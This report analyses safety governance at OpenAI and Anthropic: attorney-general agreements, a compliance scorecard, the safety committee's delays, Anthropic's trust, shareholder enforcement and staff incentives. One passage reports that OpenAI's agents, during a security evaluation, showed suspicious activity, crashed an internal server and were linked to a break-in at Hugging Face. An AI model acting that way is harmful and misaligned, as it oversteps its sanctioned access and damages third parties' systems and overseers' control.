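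The attorneys general also have less power than the list might suggest. The California agreement entitles Bonta's office to notice of a change of control, but not a veto. The office can use experts at the nonprofit's expense, but they would have three weeks to study a deal that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the office thought OpenAI had broken the agreement, it would have to go to court in San Francisco.

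The two sides can also end the agreement by mutual consent, and a future attorney general might be more willing to do so. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Investors seem to have found nonprofit control tolerable, at least in outline. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". He said this before the attorneys general secured the safety provisions, so it is little evidence of how investors view those provisions.

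### The first year under the agreements

The most detailed check on OpenAI's compliance comes from its critics. In September 2026, lawyers and advocates from two groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, rated OpenAI on 20 commitments (Not For Private Gain, 2026). They still call the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
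| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit appoints directors; committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
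| To be determined | 2 | Annual report; second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board |

Even these critics found no clear breach. But "presumed compliant" usually means they saw no sign of a violation, and for several commitments an outsider could not see one.

The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. This is some of the best evidence that a legal control has slowed a frontier lab. But his testimony doesn't cover how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and perhaps the company didn't push back only because the committee asked for little.

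The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed such evaluations three days later. All this happened during testing, so the committee's power to halt a release would have come too late. It also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

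OpenAI's written safety rules also fell behind its models. OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, at least once a year, but had not changed it since April 2025. The framework contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level. In 2026 OpenAI preliminarily judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. In August it said it would add the missing safeguards and slow its training in the meantime.

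Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The company must provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for free, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The nonprofit could probably get oversight staff if its directors asked. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". If other directors agree, they may see little need for such staff.

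Overlap between the boards may explain some of this. When the critics wrote their review, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on both boards. OpenAI appointed a second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, accepts that this met the condition about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so they largely supervise themselves.

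Christiano (2026) doesn't appear to be a loyalist, since he writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two directors can't outvote nine, but Christiano also joined the safety committee, where his vote should count for more.

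The critics also question whether other directors are independent, which the company's board judges for itself. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed in July, run companies that are among its significant customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras.

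OpenAI's company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had not done so by September 2026, and it is unclear whether the first report appeared by the anniversary in late October. Anthropic has already published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which measures the company against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from its trust. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed itself, so the report is more useful as a record of the company's stated aims than as a test of whether it has kept its promises.

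### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls Anthropic, but a trust has part of the role that the nonprofit has at OpenAI. The trust holds special shares that carry no right to profits but let it elect and remove some of the company's directors, a number that grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how these shares supplement Anthropic's structure as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

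Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees should have no financial interest in the company and should bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Parallax's *The Trust*, an unofficial account, named three trustees in spring 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, whom Anthropic identifies as the chair;
- Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
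- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former California Supreme Court justice.

According to Parallax, the trustees had elected directors including Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors a majority on the board. A Harvard Law Review chapter had estimated from the original terms that the trust would gain control by 2025 at the latest, so the trustees may have been slow to use a power they already had. None of the three trustees is best known for work on technical AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

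Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company than OpenAI's nonprofit is of OpenAI, since the named trustees are separate from the directors they elect. But its control is less direct, because it can only advise the company or replace directors who refuse to act, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release. Replacing a director is a drastic response to one unsafe release and may come too late to stop it.

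Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change or overrule the trust, and the required majority rose over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune describes a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that investors could end it.

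Anthropic's listing appears to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees received a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Outside investors therefore seem less able to remove the trust than before, while the company's leaders and staff seem more able to. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

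### Who can enforce the mission?

An attorney general can sue the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit if they neglect its purpose. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for this, and if the company is unlisted, they need a 2% stake. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that stake was worth about $10 billion, which only the nonprofit and the largest investors could easily reach on their own.

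Listing a company makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over its public purpose, because they then need at most $2 million worth of shares. When Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in May 2026, investors needed roughly $19 billion in shares to sue. At the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for 20 November, about 22,500 shares would have been enough. A rich donor who cares about AI safety could now buy enough shares to sue, or a few hundred small shareholders could combine their holdings.

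A lawsuit to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission would probably fail, because the law leaves directors so much discretion. According to Obsolete, legal scholars in mid-2025 couldn't find any case in which someone had enforced such a mission. This legal structure does more to protect directors who put the mission ahead of profit than to compel others to do so.

Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. Its lawyers said that the company, or stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, could sue the trustees. Either might well sue if the trustees cost them money, but would have little reason to object if the trustees allowed a dangerous product that sells well.

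Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary company with no such controls, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". This is too strong if it means they always choose profit. OpenAI's committee delayed models twice, and Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks shortly after the report appeared. But neither company is known to have given up much money by waiting.

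### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations have controlled large companies in Europe for generations. In Denmark, the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg each have a foundation that holds most of the votes with a minority of the shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, summarises research that found foundation-owned companies were relatively profitable. Scholars also think foundations can protect a company from short-term pressure or help it keep to its mission.

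The research points to two conditions for success. The foundation's directors should be separate from the company's managers, so that they don't adopt the managers' goals, but they should also feel like the company's owners. OpenAI's nonprofit has trouble meeting the first condition because most of its directors also govern the company. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but according to the chapter, they are unlikely to come to feel like owners because they serve one-year terms.

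Founders tend to leave foundations businesses that already work, so foundation ownership may explain less of these companies' survival than it appears to. A foundation that wants to keep its share of the votes also has to limit how many voting shares the company sells. A profitable brewer can grow from its earnings and some borrowing, but AI labs have needed tens of billions of dollars from outside investors.

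Evidence that foundations make good long-term owners also doesn't show that they would stop a company from selling its best product, as OpenAI's nonprofit may have to do. A patient foundation may let its drug company spend ten years on a new medicine, but the foundation then has more money to give away.

### Staff and suppliers who can leave

The Harvard chapter argues that labs have defended themselves against the wrong people. It starts from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders more money because it plans to run a company less responsibly. A shareholder who would gain $g$ by selling, and who minds the harm as much as losing $d$, will sell if

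$$g > p\,d$$

where $p$ is the chance that this one decision settles the outcome. With thousands of shareholders, $p$ is tiny. Someone who would pay $1 million to prevent the harm will still sell for a gain of $1,000 if $p$ is below one in a thousand. Directors who fear such a bid may drop the social aims themselves to keep the share price up.

OpenAI and Anthropic are largely protected against takeovers. The founders' votes would block a hostile bid for Anthropic, and OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any sale of the company. According to the chapter, the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also own part of the lab. An employee on a fixed salary may prefer a cautious company that will still exist in ten years, but one with shares worth millions gains more from a risky success and can threaten to leave.

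Labs create this problem by paying partly in shares, because they need scarce people and computers before they have enough cash to pay for them. One employee who signed the November 2023 letter supporting Altman later told Obsolete, "People had millions of dollars on the line", because of a planned sale of staff shares. The employee added that many colleagues didn't trust Altman but thought the company would die if they refused to sign. OpenAI's lawyers said there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted only for money.

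Most of these controls offer little protection against employees or suppliers who can leave. A strict cap on returns would reduce what employees stand to gain, but might send them to a rival without a cap. A supplier with non-voting shares can still withhold computers. At Anthropic, employees might not need to threaten to resign, since they could overrule the trust by voting with the founders.

But the threat to resign is only credible if enough is at stake. Few engineers would resign because a committee delayed one model by a month, which fits Kolter's account of two delays that met no resistance. More would resign over a year's pause that halved the value of everyone's shares. The chapter's argument therefore applies best to large sacrifices, which no frontier lab has yet made, and is a weaker reason to dismiss a safety committee's ordinary powers.

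An attorney general is harder to push aside, because OpenAI's legal duties would remain even if its whole staff resigned. But California also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. The agreement opens with praise for the company's "thousands of jobs" and its contribution of over $1 billion a year to the state's economy, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters there. A threat to leave might therefore influence Bonta's office. It would have less influence on Delaware's, whose authority comes from OpenAI's incorporation in that state.

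The chapter suggests changing what staff and investors gain from mission drift. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it caused accidents. But some dangers would take longer to appear, and whoever measured safety would control employees' pay. The lab could also borrow money on terms that penalise drift. One proposed bond does not have to be repaid if the borrower meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce the value of everyone else's holdings.

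When the chapter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and it expressed doubt that they could find enough lenders who cared about safety. Anthropic has since gone public, so it could now offer such a bond to millions of people. The bond's terms would have to define the promise precisely enough for a court to tell when the company had broken it. For example, a bond tied to the pause commitment in Anthropic's original safety policy might have turned into shares in February 2026, when the company removed that commitment.
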